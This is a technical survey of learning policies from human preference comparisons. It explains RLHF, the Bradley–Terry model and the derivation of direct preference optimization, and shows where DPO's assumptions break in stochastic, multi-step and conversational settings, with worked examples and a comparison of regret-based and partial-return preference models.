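# Learning from preferences in general Markov decision processes with off-policy data

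## Learning a policy from comparisons: the terms and the standard method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to act well when nobody can write down a formula for doing so. People compare examples of behaviour and say which they prefer, and an algorithm uses their choices to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. ChatGPT made RLHF famous, but its early applications were often in control problems, such as steering a simulated robot (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Much of the later practice developed around text and relies on conditions that text happens to satisfy.

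A laboratory that wants a robot arm to open a drawer might have recordings from several mediocre controllers. One reaches the handle and loses it, and another opens the drawer about half the time. Running the arm again is slow and wears out the hardware, so the laboratory asks people to watch pairs of short clips from the recordings and say which is better. It hopes to use their answers to train a controller that outperforms all the recorded ones. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, simulated a version of this case. They trained controllers on six manipulation tasks until each succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes from each, and compared 64-step segments, using labels from an expert model, not people.

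Rating two chatbot answers to the same prompt is similar to comparing two clips of the arm, but a good deal simpler. The two answers have the same starting point, and each is complete when the annotator reads it. Each new word only makes the text longer. Two clips of the arm may begin with the gripper in different places, and both may stop before the drawer moves, so the annotator has to guess what would have come next. The handle may also slip because of bad luck rather than bad control. The controller that made the clip is also not the one the laboratory is now training.

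### The terms

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), a reward function r(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. For the arm, a state is the positions of the joints, the gripper and the drawer, and an action is a motor command. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ after a command. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The reward might be 1 when the drawer opens and 0 otherwise. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

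A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it for a full episode produces a trajectory. A segment is any stretch of recorded states and actions that an annotator compares with another, such as two seconds of the gripper closing on the handle. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, and the partial return is the same sum within a segment, with or without discounting. In preference learning the recordings contain no rewards, so the learner tries to infer the reward function.

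Two further functions measure how good a situation is. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s onward under a given policy, and Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. An asterisk marks the versions for an optimal policy, which satisfy

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)], V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a).

The optimal advantage A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is never positive, and its size is the expected return an action gives up compared with acting optimally. Suppose γ is 1, the gripper has hold of the handle, and the best policy opens the drawer from here with probability 0.9. Then V*(s) = 0.9. If jerking the handle now and acting optimally afterwards succeeds with probability 0.6, then Q*(s, jerk) = 0.6 and the advantage of jerking is −0.3, even when the jerk happens to work.

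The policy that produced the recorded data is called the behaviour policy, and the recordings in the arm's store come from several. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways of using data. On-policy data come from the policy being trained, so the arm has to run again after each round of updates. Off-policy data come from any other policy, for instance from a buffer that also holds clips from earlier versions of the arm's policy. Offline learning uses a dataset collected once, and the new policy does not run on the arm until training is over. Unlike a classic off-policy learner, an offline learner cannot try an action during training and see what happens. The laboratory, with its store of recordings, is in the offline setting.

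### From comparisons to a reward function

People who compare the same two items do not always agree. In the experiments behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports, labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A preference model therefore gives a probability and not a verdict. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns a score to each option and passes the difference between the scores through a logistic function. With R̂(σ) for the sum of estimated rewards r̂(s,a) over segment σ,

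P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R̂(σ¹) − R̂(σ²)])).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A score difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with rating points in place of reward and games in place of comparisons.

To fit r̂, the learner minimizes the cross-entropy loss summed over the dataset. A comparison in which the annotator chose σ¹ contributes −log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²). If the model predicts that a clip will be chosen with probability 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chooses that clip and 1.31 when the annotator chooses the other. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model assigned to the clip the annotator did not choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Labels to which the model assigned low probability therefore change the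 reward function more. If the annotator finds the clips equally good, each clip counts as the chosen one with weight one half.

Each label applies to a whole segment, but r̂ scores single steps, so it has to learn those scores from many comparisons. Suppose a firm grip on the handle appears in many clips, alongside many different movements. If annotators tend to choose the clips that contain it, the loss falls when r̂ gives that step a higher score. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change them as long as the segments have the same length. Practitioners therefore fix the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

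Using summed reward as the score is a hypothesis about human preferences that the logistic form doesn't require. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found it in nearly all the recent work they discuss. They proposed replacing the sum with regret, which measures how far a segment departs from optimal decisions.

### The two-stage method in control

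Once the reward function r̂ is fitted, ordinary reinforcement learning can be used to find the policy with the highest expected return under it. Fitting the reward and then optimizing it are the two stages of standard RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to deep neural networks and ran both stages at once, as a loop of three processes.

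1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from those trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person chooses one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the new model goes back to the first process.

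Policy-gradient methods updated the policies for the simulated robots and the games. In outline, such a method runs the current policy, measures the return that followed each action, and makes an action more probable if its return exceeded a baseline. In the basic on-policy form, it then discards the samples and runs the new policy.

Christiano and colleagues also trained several reward models on resampled data and averaged their outputs. They sent people the pairs on which these models disagreed most, although choosing queries this way hurt performance in some tasks. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better, so no predicted probability can exceed 0.95. The reward model learned much less per comparison from single frames than from short clips, and people needed a moment to understand even a very short clip.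 Since the system could not reset the simulator to an arbitrary state, the two clips in a pair generally began from different states. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparisons harder to interpret, but report that the method still worked.

With 700 comparisons from people or from a synthetic labeller, the method performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, though its training was less stable. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. These results depended on collecting comparisons throughout training. When the comparisons came only from the start, the learned reward was poor.

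### The same method for language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to text. Labellers saw four continuations of the same passage and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write text that the reward model scored highly. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model to the original 86% of the time.

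A language model, unlike a robot controller with random initial weights, already does most things right before this training begins, and there is much to lose. Ziegler and colleagues therefore did not maximize the learned reward alone. For a prompt x and an answer y they used

R(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is a fixed reference policy, here the model before tuning. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become twice as probable as under the reference costs 0.07 of reward. An answer that has become 22,000 times as probable costs a full point. The penalty keeps some variety in the output, and it stops the policy from wandering off to text on which the reward model has no training.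 In the style tasks it had a third use: the labellers judged only style, and closeness to the original model kept the text coherent.

Most later work followed the InstructGPT procedure. Labellers first wrote demonstrations, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, and a reward model learned from the rankings on 33,000 prompts. Most of the ranked answers came from the imitation-trained models and some from models already tuned by reinforcement learning, so they were similar to what the policy in training would produce. Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty at every token for diverging from the imitation-trained model.

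In that last stage, each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. This is a contextual bandit, the one-step case of an MDP, in which the action has no next state to influence. One can also treat each token as an action, which gives a sequence of states, but the transitions are deterministic because each token only extends the text. Lambert lists similar differences from ordinary reinforcement learning: a learned reward in place of the environment's own, no state transitions, and a single undiscounted reward for the whole response. He adds that conversations of several turns can count as longer episodes. Developers now combine RLHF with other training stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but the KL-penalized reward is still the textbook objective.

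The two-stage method is also standard for a fixed set of recordings. According to Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry reward to the labelled pairs, use it to assign a reward to every step in the recordings, and then run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. The robot arm example fits this setting because its trajectories have no rewards and come from one or several behaviour policies, some of the segments have been compared, and the learner has no further contact with the environment.

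### What the method takes for granted

The successes above came under favourable conditions, which text generation or a fast simulator easily provides. Hardly any method needs all of them. Christiano and colleagues already did without a common starting state, and methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) and contrastive preference learning (CPL), do without some of the conditions but still need others.

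| Working assumption | Difficulty it removes |
|---|---|
| Each episode has one decision, or transitions are deterministic | Luck in the transitions cannot make a bad action look good or a good one look bad. |
| Both options start from the same state | The annotator judges what the policy did, not how favourable its starting position was. |
| Preferences follow summed reward | A comparison gives direct evidence about rewards, and the learner can fit them without computing what happens after the segment. |
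| The data lie close to the policy in training | Estimates of reward and value need not stretch to behaviour that the data lack. |
| New samples are available | The learner can run its current policy to see what it does, and people can correct the reward model where it errs. |

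## From single answers to sequences of actions: when direct preference optimization stops being valid

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons, instead of first fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same KL-penalized objective that the two-stage method maximizes. The derivation relies on both answers in a comparison having the same prompt. Repeating it for a robot arm, or for an assistant in mid-conversation, produces further terms that may not cancel.

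### One prompt and one answer

For a prompt x, the objective is the average over the policy's own answers of

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Now take the reference policy and reweight each answer according to its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy.

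This does not yet help with training, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could write. DPO gets around the problem by solving for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt. It cancels. If y_w is the answer the annotator chose, y_l the other one and σ the logistic function, the loss for one comparison is

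−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the loss of an ordinary reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and people choose the first 73% of the time. The reward difference is then 1. With β = 1, the fitted policy gives the first answer with probability 0.73, the same rate at which people choose it. With β = 0.1, the odds of it giving the first answer are about 22,000 to 1.

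The learner can drop Z(x) in this setting because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. It can therefore use whichever equivalent reward is most convenient. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did as well or better on summarization and single-turn dialogue. They drew the answers from the reference policy where they could. For public datasets of unknown origin, they first trained a reference to imitate the chosen answers.

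Many variants followed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this same formula for one prompt and two responses and sorts the variants by the part of the loss they modify.

### The same derivation over several steps

Suppose now that the policy acts repeatedly and pays the penalty β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] at every step. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s after deducting these penalties, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Choosing an action in a given state is then a bandit problem with Q in place of the reward, and the formula for the optimal policy carries over:

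β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s).

V(s) has taken the place of β log Z(x). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

If the episode ends after one action, V(s′) is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the reference policy is uniform over the actions, the penalty is an entropy bonus up to a constant. This second case is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where β is usually written as α.

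An annotator compares segments, so the next step is to add up the discounted rewards of a segment with k actions. Most of the values cancel between neighbouring steps, but not quite all of them. The reward formula contains the average value over the states that could have come next, while the following step starts from the state that did come next. Keeping track of the difference gives

Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) = β Σ γᵗ log[π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)]

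  + V(s_0) − γᵏ V(s_k)

  + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})] ),

where the sums run from t = 0 to k − 1. The expectation covers the states that can follow s_t and a_t. DPO keeps only the log ratios. If preferences follow summed reward, that is correct when everything after the log ratios is equal for the two segments, and wrong otherwise.

V(s_0) cancels when both segments start in the same state. Suppose the arm loses one point for every second until the drawer is open. One recording starts 3 seconds from success and another starts 8 seconds from it, and neither controller makes a mistake. The returns are −3 and −8, a difference due entirely to the starting positions, so an annotator who goes by summed reward chooses the first recording 99% of the time. A loss made of log ratios alone then lowers the probability of the actions in the longer recording, although each of them was right.

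The term γᵏ V(s_k) vanishes when both segments run to the end of the episode, where no further reward can follow. Clips that stop early cause a different error. Suppose the only reward is 1 for opening the drawer, and both clips begin with the gripper on the handle. In one the arm holds on, and its chance of eventual success stays at 0.9. In the other it lets go, and the chance falls to 0.3. Neither clip contains any reward, so under the summed-reward model the annotator has no preference. DPO would take the tie as evidence that letting go is as good as holding on. (Most people would surely pick the first clip, which is one reason to doubt that they judge by summed reward.)

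The last sum measures luck. Each term compares the value of the state that occurred with the average value over the states that could have occurred. When transitions are deterministic, only one next state is possible, so every term is zero. Luck in a segment's last transition also drops out, because the segment ends before that luck can affect any of its rewards. In the formula, the gain or loss in V(s_k) appears with opposite signs in the luck term and the end term, so it cancels.

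Text generation within a single reply meets all three conditions, because the two answers share a prompt, both are complete and each token only extends the text. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) reach the same conditions by a different argument in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, which shows that preferences based on regret and preferences based on summed reward coincide when the segments share a starting state, end in terminal states and have deterministic transitions. They also believe that people comparing segments rarely ignore the starting state, the end state and luck altogether.

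### A safe action and a gamble

Random transitions can add noise to the labels and can also reverse the order of two actions, as this constructed example shows. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives 2 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, which is −0.2 on average. Every episode starts in the same state and runs to its end, so luck is the only leftover term.

Suppose annotators see what happened and judge by the payoff, with the usual logistic noise. A gamble that succeeds pays one point more than the safe action, so annotators prefer it in 73% of comparisons. They almost never prefer a gamble that fails. Overall, they prefer the gamble in 0.9 × 0.73, or about 66%, of comparisons, so a policy fitted to the action choices alone, with a uniform reference and α = 1, will gamble with probability 0.66. The correct policy under the same regularization depends on the difference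 in average payoff, −0.2 − 1 = −1.2, and gambles with probability 0.23.

| Policy | Probability of gambling | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fitted to the action choices | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Correct for α = 1 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

After training, the policy does worse than choosing at random. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of the gamble's 66% win rate more precise. Weakening the regularization makes the policy even worse, and at α = 0.1 it gambles more than 99% of the time. The labels also barely depend on the size of the loss. If the bad outcome were worth −200 instead of −20, the gamble would average −18.2 but still win about 66% of comparisons, because gambles that end badly already lose nearly all their comparisons at −20.

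The error arises because DPO leaves out the luck term in the last section's formula and attributes the whole preference to the action. Under the correct policy, the log ratio for gambling is log(0.23/0.5), or −0.77, and V(s_0) is 0.57. These add up to −0.2, the average payoff of a gamble. The luck term adds 2.2 when the gamble wins and subtracts 19.8 when it loses, which gives the actual payoffs of 2 and −20.

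Luck averages out in the returns, since 0.9 × 2.2 equals 0.1 × 19.8, but not in the annotator's choices. These depend on the return through a logistic curve, which flattens at both ends, so a loss of 21 points relative to the safe action lowers the probability of being chosen only slightly more than a loss of 5. If the payoffs were a hundred times smaller, the curve would be nearly straight over the relevant range, and the gamble would win 49.7% of comparisons, almost exactly the rate its average payoff implies. The fitted policy would then be nearly right if α were reduced by the same factor. Random outcomes are therefore a problem when they are large compared with the differences annotators can just about tell apart. An occasional broken gripper could do much more harm than a slightly noisy motor.

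Showing annotators several outcomes of the same decision also helps. If they compared the safe payoff with the average payoff of ten gambles, the gamble would win only 35% of the time. Collecting these outcomes requires a simulator or another way to return to the same state, and a laboratory with a fixed set of recordings has neither.

#### What a reward model needs to see

The two-stage method can avoid the reversal because it can treat outcomes and decisions separately. Suppose the reward model scores the resulting state, which is a safe result, a win or a loss. Fitting it to the comparisons gives a win a score 1 higher than the safe result and a loss a score 21 lower. The second stage weights these scores by how often each outcome occurs, which gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 21 = −1.2 relative to the safe result, and arrives at the correct policy. The frequencies may come from fresh trials, a simulator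 or the recordings, including those that nobody has compared.

Both ingredients are necessary. A reward model that receives only the initial state and the chosen action cannot distinguish a win from a loss. It fits the 66%, as DPO does, so the reinforcement learning stage optimizes the wrong reward even when it works well. Reward models for language models are usually set up this way. Knox and colleagues note that the learned reward functions behind several well-known chatbots take the conversation and the reply as input, but not the next state.

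The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned how bad a loss is, which may take a great deal of data. The gamble comes out worse than the safe action only if the model scores a loss more than 9 points below the safe result. At a gap of 9 points, the loss would win about one comparison in 8,100. A few hundred comparisons, all won by the safe result, are too few to distinguish a gap of 21 from a gap of 7, and with a gap of 7 the gamble looks better than the safe action. Comparisons with outcomes of intermediate quality would help, since the model could then add up several smaller gaps. A separate reward model can give the correct answer in principle, but a modest dataset may not be enough for the model to learn it.

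If the annotators knew the odds and judged the decision by its average payoff, the gamble would win 23% of comparisons and DPO would be right. The reversal therefore depends on whether people judge by results, which is an empirical question. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, describe the same danger for reinforcement learning in general. A poor policy may occasionally reach a good state, and an optimal policy a bad one, so an observed sequence is unreliable evidence about the policy that produced it. They trace DPO's assumptions to the deterministic setting of language-model training. Recordings from several policies make the problem harder, because a bad result may then reflect either bad luck or a weak behaviour policy.

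### DPO token by token

The first derivation of DPO treated a whole response as one action, whereas PPO trains a language model one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) removed this mismatch by treating each token as an action. It assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end of the reply, without discounting. Under these assumptions the leftover terms vanish, and the loss contains the sum of the token log ratios for each response.

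This is the loss that DPO already used. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole response. The training stays the same, but the new derivation lets us interpret each token's β log(π/π_ref) as an optimal advantage and the network's raw output scores as the Q-values of some reward function.

The argument relies on an older result about which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. With one answer per prompt, any function of the prompt can be added. In a sequence, a bonus that depends on the state can change the best policy, because actions influence which states come next. For example, a bonus for having the gripper near the handle could teach the arm to hover there. Without discounting, a bonus of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is safe for any function Φ, because the intermediate terms cancel when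 the bonuses are summed over the sequence. The token log ratio equals the original reward plus such a bonus, with V as Φ. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it therefore leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward and, under their conditions, to the same preferences.

Using the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies even when transitions are random. Only the claim about preferences fails in the gamble. The log ratios still describe the right policy, but they can no longer be inferred from the annotators' choices.

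Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, to summarize Reddit posts. They first tested whether comparisons of whole summaries had taught the model which tokens mattered. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer for an entry-level position, changed it to describe a $250,000 offer for a management position, and computed the log ratio of every token. Both errors stood out in the log ratios, while the values for the remaining tokens were similar to before. This is encouraging, but the researchers inspected only a few examples and call for a larger study.

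A second experiment used beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable ones. The derivation implies that searching for probable text under a DPO model is equivalent to searching for text with a high learned reward, because the values of the intermediate states cancel here as well. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 test posts with the summaries that people had preferred. Searching with five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary decoding. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign of over-optimization, meaning that the search had begun to favor text that scored well only because of errors in the learned reward.

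They also explain why the probability of the chosen answers often falls during DPO training, even though the method is meant to favour them. Averaged over answers from the reference policy, the log ratio of the trained policy to the reference equals minus the KL divergence from the reference to the trained policy, so it cannot be positive. Developers commonly train the reference on the chosen answers first. Any departure from that reference then lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers, and the model shifts probability towards text outside the dataset. The comparisons provide little information about the quality of that text. The same shift could do more harm in a robot that has to act on untested commands.

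### Other problems with deterministic transitions

Appending tokens is a very simple transition. The next state is also certain in a board game against a fixed opponent or a simulator without noise, but different routes can lead to the same state and an episode may have no natural end. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extended DPO to this broader class of deterministic MDPs.

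They replaced the KL divergence penalty at each step with a penalty on the difference in occupancy, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later visits. The expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, but a non-linear function of the policy itself. A policy can leave a state only as often as it arrives or starts there, so the frequencies must satisfy one constraint per state. Each constraint has a multiplier that acts as the value of its state.

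The rest of the argument is much as before. Each reward equals a log ratio of occupancies, plus a constant and a difference between the values of neighbouring states. Because transitions are deterministic, the expected value after an action equals the value of the recorded next state, so the intermediate values cancel. The value of the starting state cancels between two trajectories with the same start, and because episodes never end, discounting shrinks the end term to zero. With random transitions, the expected value would again differ from the recorded one, and the new penalty does not correct for this.

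The method would be difficult to use because the fitted frequencies have to satisfy all the consistency constraints and the loss requires the occupancy of the reference policy, which is hard to compute. Nika and colleagues suggest treating the part of the loss that contains this occupancy as a quantity to tune. But that part varies between pairs of trajectories, so a single tuned number could only approximate it.

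Nika and colleagues mainly compare the two methods statistically, using proofs and no experiments. They assume that rewards are linear in d_R features and that the logarithm of the policy (in MDPs, of the occupancy) is linear in d_P features, up to normalization. With n comparisons, and setting aside the loss due to regularization, the two-stage method's error bound scales as √(d_R/n). DPO's scales as √(d_P/n) with the best β. If the policy needs a hundred times as many features as the reward, DPO's bound is ten times as large, other factors being equal. Nika and colleagues expect this imbalance to be typical of MDPs, where even a simple reward may call for a complicated policy. For example, the reward for opening a drawer depends on one fact about the drawer, while the policy has to coordinate every joint of the arm. So even where the leftover terms cancel, skipping the reward model may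 lead to larger errors.

### Conversations and tool-using agents

A chatbot meets the conditions within a reply but stops meeting them as soon as the user answers. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far, the action is the assistant's whole reply, and the user's next message is the transition. Knox and colleagues insist that writing a reply token by token is a way of choosing an action from a very large set, and involves no interaction with the environment, which here is the human. They point out that developers of systems such as ChatGPT and the dialogue agent Sparrow treated each turn as a separate bandit problem, which in effect sets the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues found no explanation for this choice.

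No one could have detected this mistake from the comparisons. When a segment has only one action, its partial return is the immediate reward, so the learned reward is the same for every γ. But the best policy under that reward can change with γ. Knox and colleagues offer a more charitable interpretation, in which annotators already take the future into account and the network learns the optimal advantage. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then right for the whole conversation. The computation is the same under both interpretations, so its validity depends on what annotators had in mind.

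A constructed example shows what can go wrong when annotators consider only the immediate reply. A user asks an ambiguous question. The assistant can guess, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the conversation, or ask what the user means, which gives no reward now but leads to an answer with a reward of 3. Annotators who judge by immediate reward choose the guess 73% of the time. With α = 1, no discounting and a uniform reference, the correct policy asks with probability 0.88. Both replies start from the same state and no random transition has occurred yet, so the error comes entirely from ignoring the value of what follows.

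Comparing whole conversations takes the later answer into account, but it also includes the user's replies. After the assistant guesses, one user might mention the missing detail without being asked, so that the conversation ends well, while another user might not. If annotators judge conversations by how they end, DPO credits the assistant's guess for a good outcome that came from the first user's help.

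Treating the entire conversation as a single long answer does not make the original derivation valid, because the derivation assumes that the policy can choose any distribution over answers, and an assistant cannot choose what the user says. The algebra appears to work because the derivation places no limit on answer length. The probabilities of the user's messages are the same under the trained and reference policies, so they cancel from the log ratio and only the assistant's tokens remain in the loss. In the safe-or-gamble example, however, reweighting whole episodes by their payoff would give 71% winning gambles, 29% safe actions and practically no losing gambles. No policy can produce this distribution, because gambles lose a tenth of the time.

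| What the annotator compares | Same start? | No value left at the end? | No luck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies to one prompt, as a complete task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two short clips of a robot arm | Usually not | No | No |
| Two full robot episodes from one starting position | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two replies in the middle of a conversation | Yes | No | Yes, until the user answers |
| Two whole conversations with the same opening | Yes | Yes | No |
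| Two agent runs on one task, with repeatable tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two agent runs on one task, with live tools | Yes | Yes | No |

In 2024 Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues named conversations and agents among the promising uses of their token-level derivation. For conversations they proposed trees, in which several continuations branch off from the same point. A tree has an advantage over separate transcripts if it also contains several user replies to the same assistant message, because the average result across those replies comes closer to the expected value in the formula than a single result does. They also call methods such as PPO inapplicable to multi-turn conversation, which seems too strong. Policy-gradient methods can handle random transitions, but they need user replies to the current policy, either from real people or from a good enough simulator.

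Rafailov and colleagues give the example of an agent that browses the web before it answers and receives feedback on the final answer. They write that DPO on complete trajectories could learn optimal exploration, meaning which information to look for. Their proof supports this when the same call in the same situation always returns the same result. A calculator and a search over a fixed collection of documents meet this condition, but the luck terms return with a live search engine, a shop whose stock changes or a program that sometimes times out.

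Tools with repeatable results are not a complete safeguard either. Suppose an agent can check a file before deleting it, or delete it without checking. The result for any one file is certain. But if the agent cannot tell from its context which files matter, it has to apply one rule to all of them. Across the training tasks, deleting without checking then behaves like the gamble: it saves a little time in nine cases out of ten and destroys something important in the other. Annotators who compare finished runs will therefore mostly favour the quicker one.

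## What a preference measures: reward collected or quality of decisions

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. The regret model that Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 assumes instead that people prefer the clip with better decisions. It uses the same loss function as the standard model and changes only the score given to each clip.

### Two models in a corridor

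The partial-return model is the usual Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of a segment's rewards as its score. The regret model keeps the logistic function but bases the score on how much expected return the actions gave up. Without discounting, the regret of a segment is

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t)] = −Σ A*(s_t,a_t),

and people tend to choose the segment with less of it:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = logistic( regret(σ²) − regret(σ¹) ).

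An optimal action adds nothing to this sum and any other action adds a positive amount, so a segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. With discounting, both models weight step t by γᵗ.

Suppose an agent in a corridor loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best possible return from d steps away is −d. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose either clip with probability 0.50. Steps towards the goal have no regret, but each step away has a regret of 2, because it loses a point and adds a step to the remaining journey. The two clips therefore have regrets of 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that people will choose the first with probability 0.98.

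The same disagreement occurs in any task where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess or football. If only the final result earns reward, the partial-return model predicts a tie between any two clips from the middle of a chess game, even if a player gives away the queen in one of them.

The models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, a crash is imminent at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a crash and 5 for a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty, so the partial-return model gives it a probability above 0.99 of being preferred. But its regret is 100, because the car started out safe and a crash is now certain. The regret model predicts a preference for the second clip,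 which has no regret if a scrape was the best outcome still available.

### Good decisions and lucky results

If transitions are deterministic, the values of the intermediate states cancel and regret takes a simpler form:

regret_d(σ) = V*(s_0) − [ Σ r(s_t,a_t) + V*(s_k) ].

The deterministic form of regret, regret_d, is the optimal expected return from the segment's start state, minus the reward collected in the segment and the optimal expected return from its end state. Unlike the partial-return model, it accounts for where the segment starts and ends. When transitions are random, regret_d no longer equals the expected form, Σ [V* − Q*], because it also includes the effect of chance in the transitions.

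Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery ticket that costs 2 and pays 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the optimal decision is not to buy.

| Segment | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losing ticket | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Winning ticket | 998 | −998 | 1 |

The deterministic form credits the buyer for winning, and the negative value means that the segment did better than an optimal policy does on average. The expected form counts 1 against buying the ticket, whether or not it wins. If people follow the expected form, they prefer the clip without a ticket 73% of the time, even when the other clip shows someone winning 1,000. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, only labels based on the expected form would have kept DPO from learning to gamble.

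Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption about people. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they judge. For annotators who judge results, they suggest using the deterministic form, which still takes the start and end states into account.

They concede two further assumptions. The first is that choices follow a logistic curve over some score, as in the Luce–Shepard rule, the usual model of choice in economics and psychology. The second is that people can recognize optimal behaviour, which is less plausible in fields where they have little expertise. This is a demanding assumption for the robot arm, because to judge a slip of the gripper by its regret, the annotator has to know how well the best possible controller would have done from the same position. An annotator who believes that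 every controller would slip there will not count the slip against the clip.

### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

A preference model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it determine the reward function, up to changes that leave the optimal policies the same. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model has this property. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only segments containing only optimal actions reach it. With unlimited labels for every pair of segments, a learner can find the segments that never lose more than half their comparisons against any other segment. The actions in those segments are exactly the optimal ones, so any reward function that reproduces the labels must have the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it holds with or without noise in the labels. It also holds when the discount factor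 is unknown.

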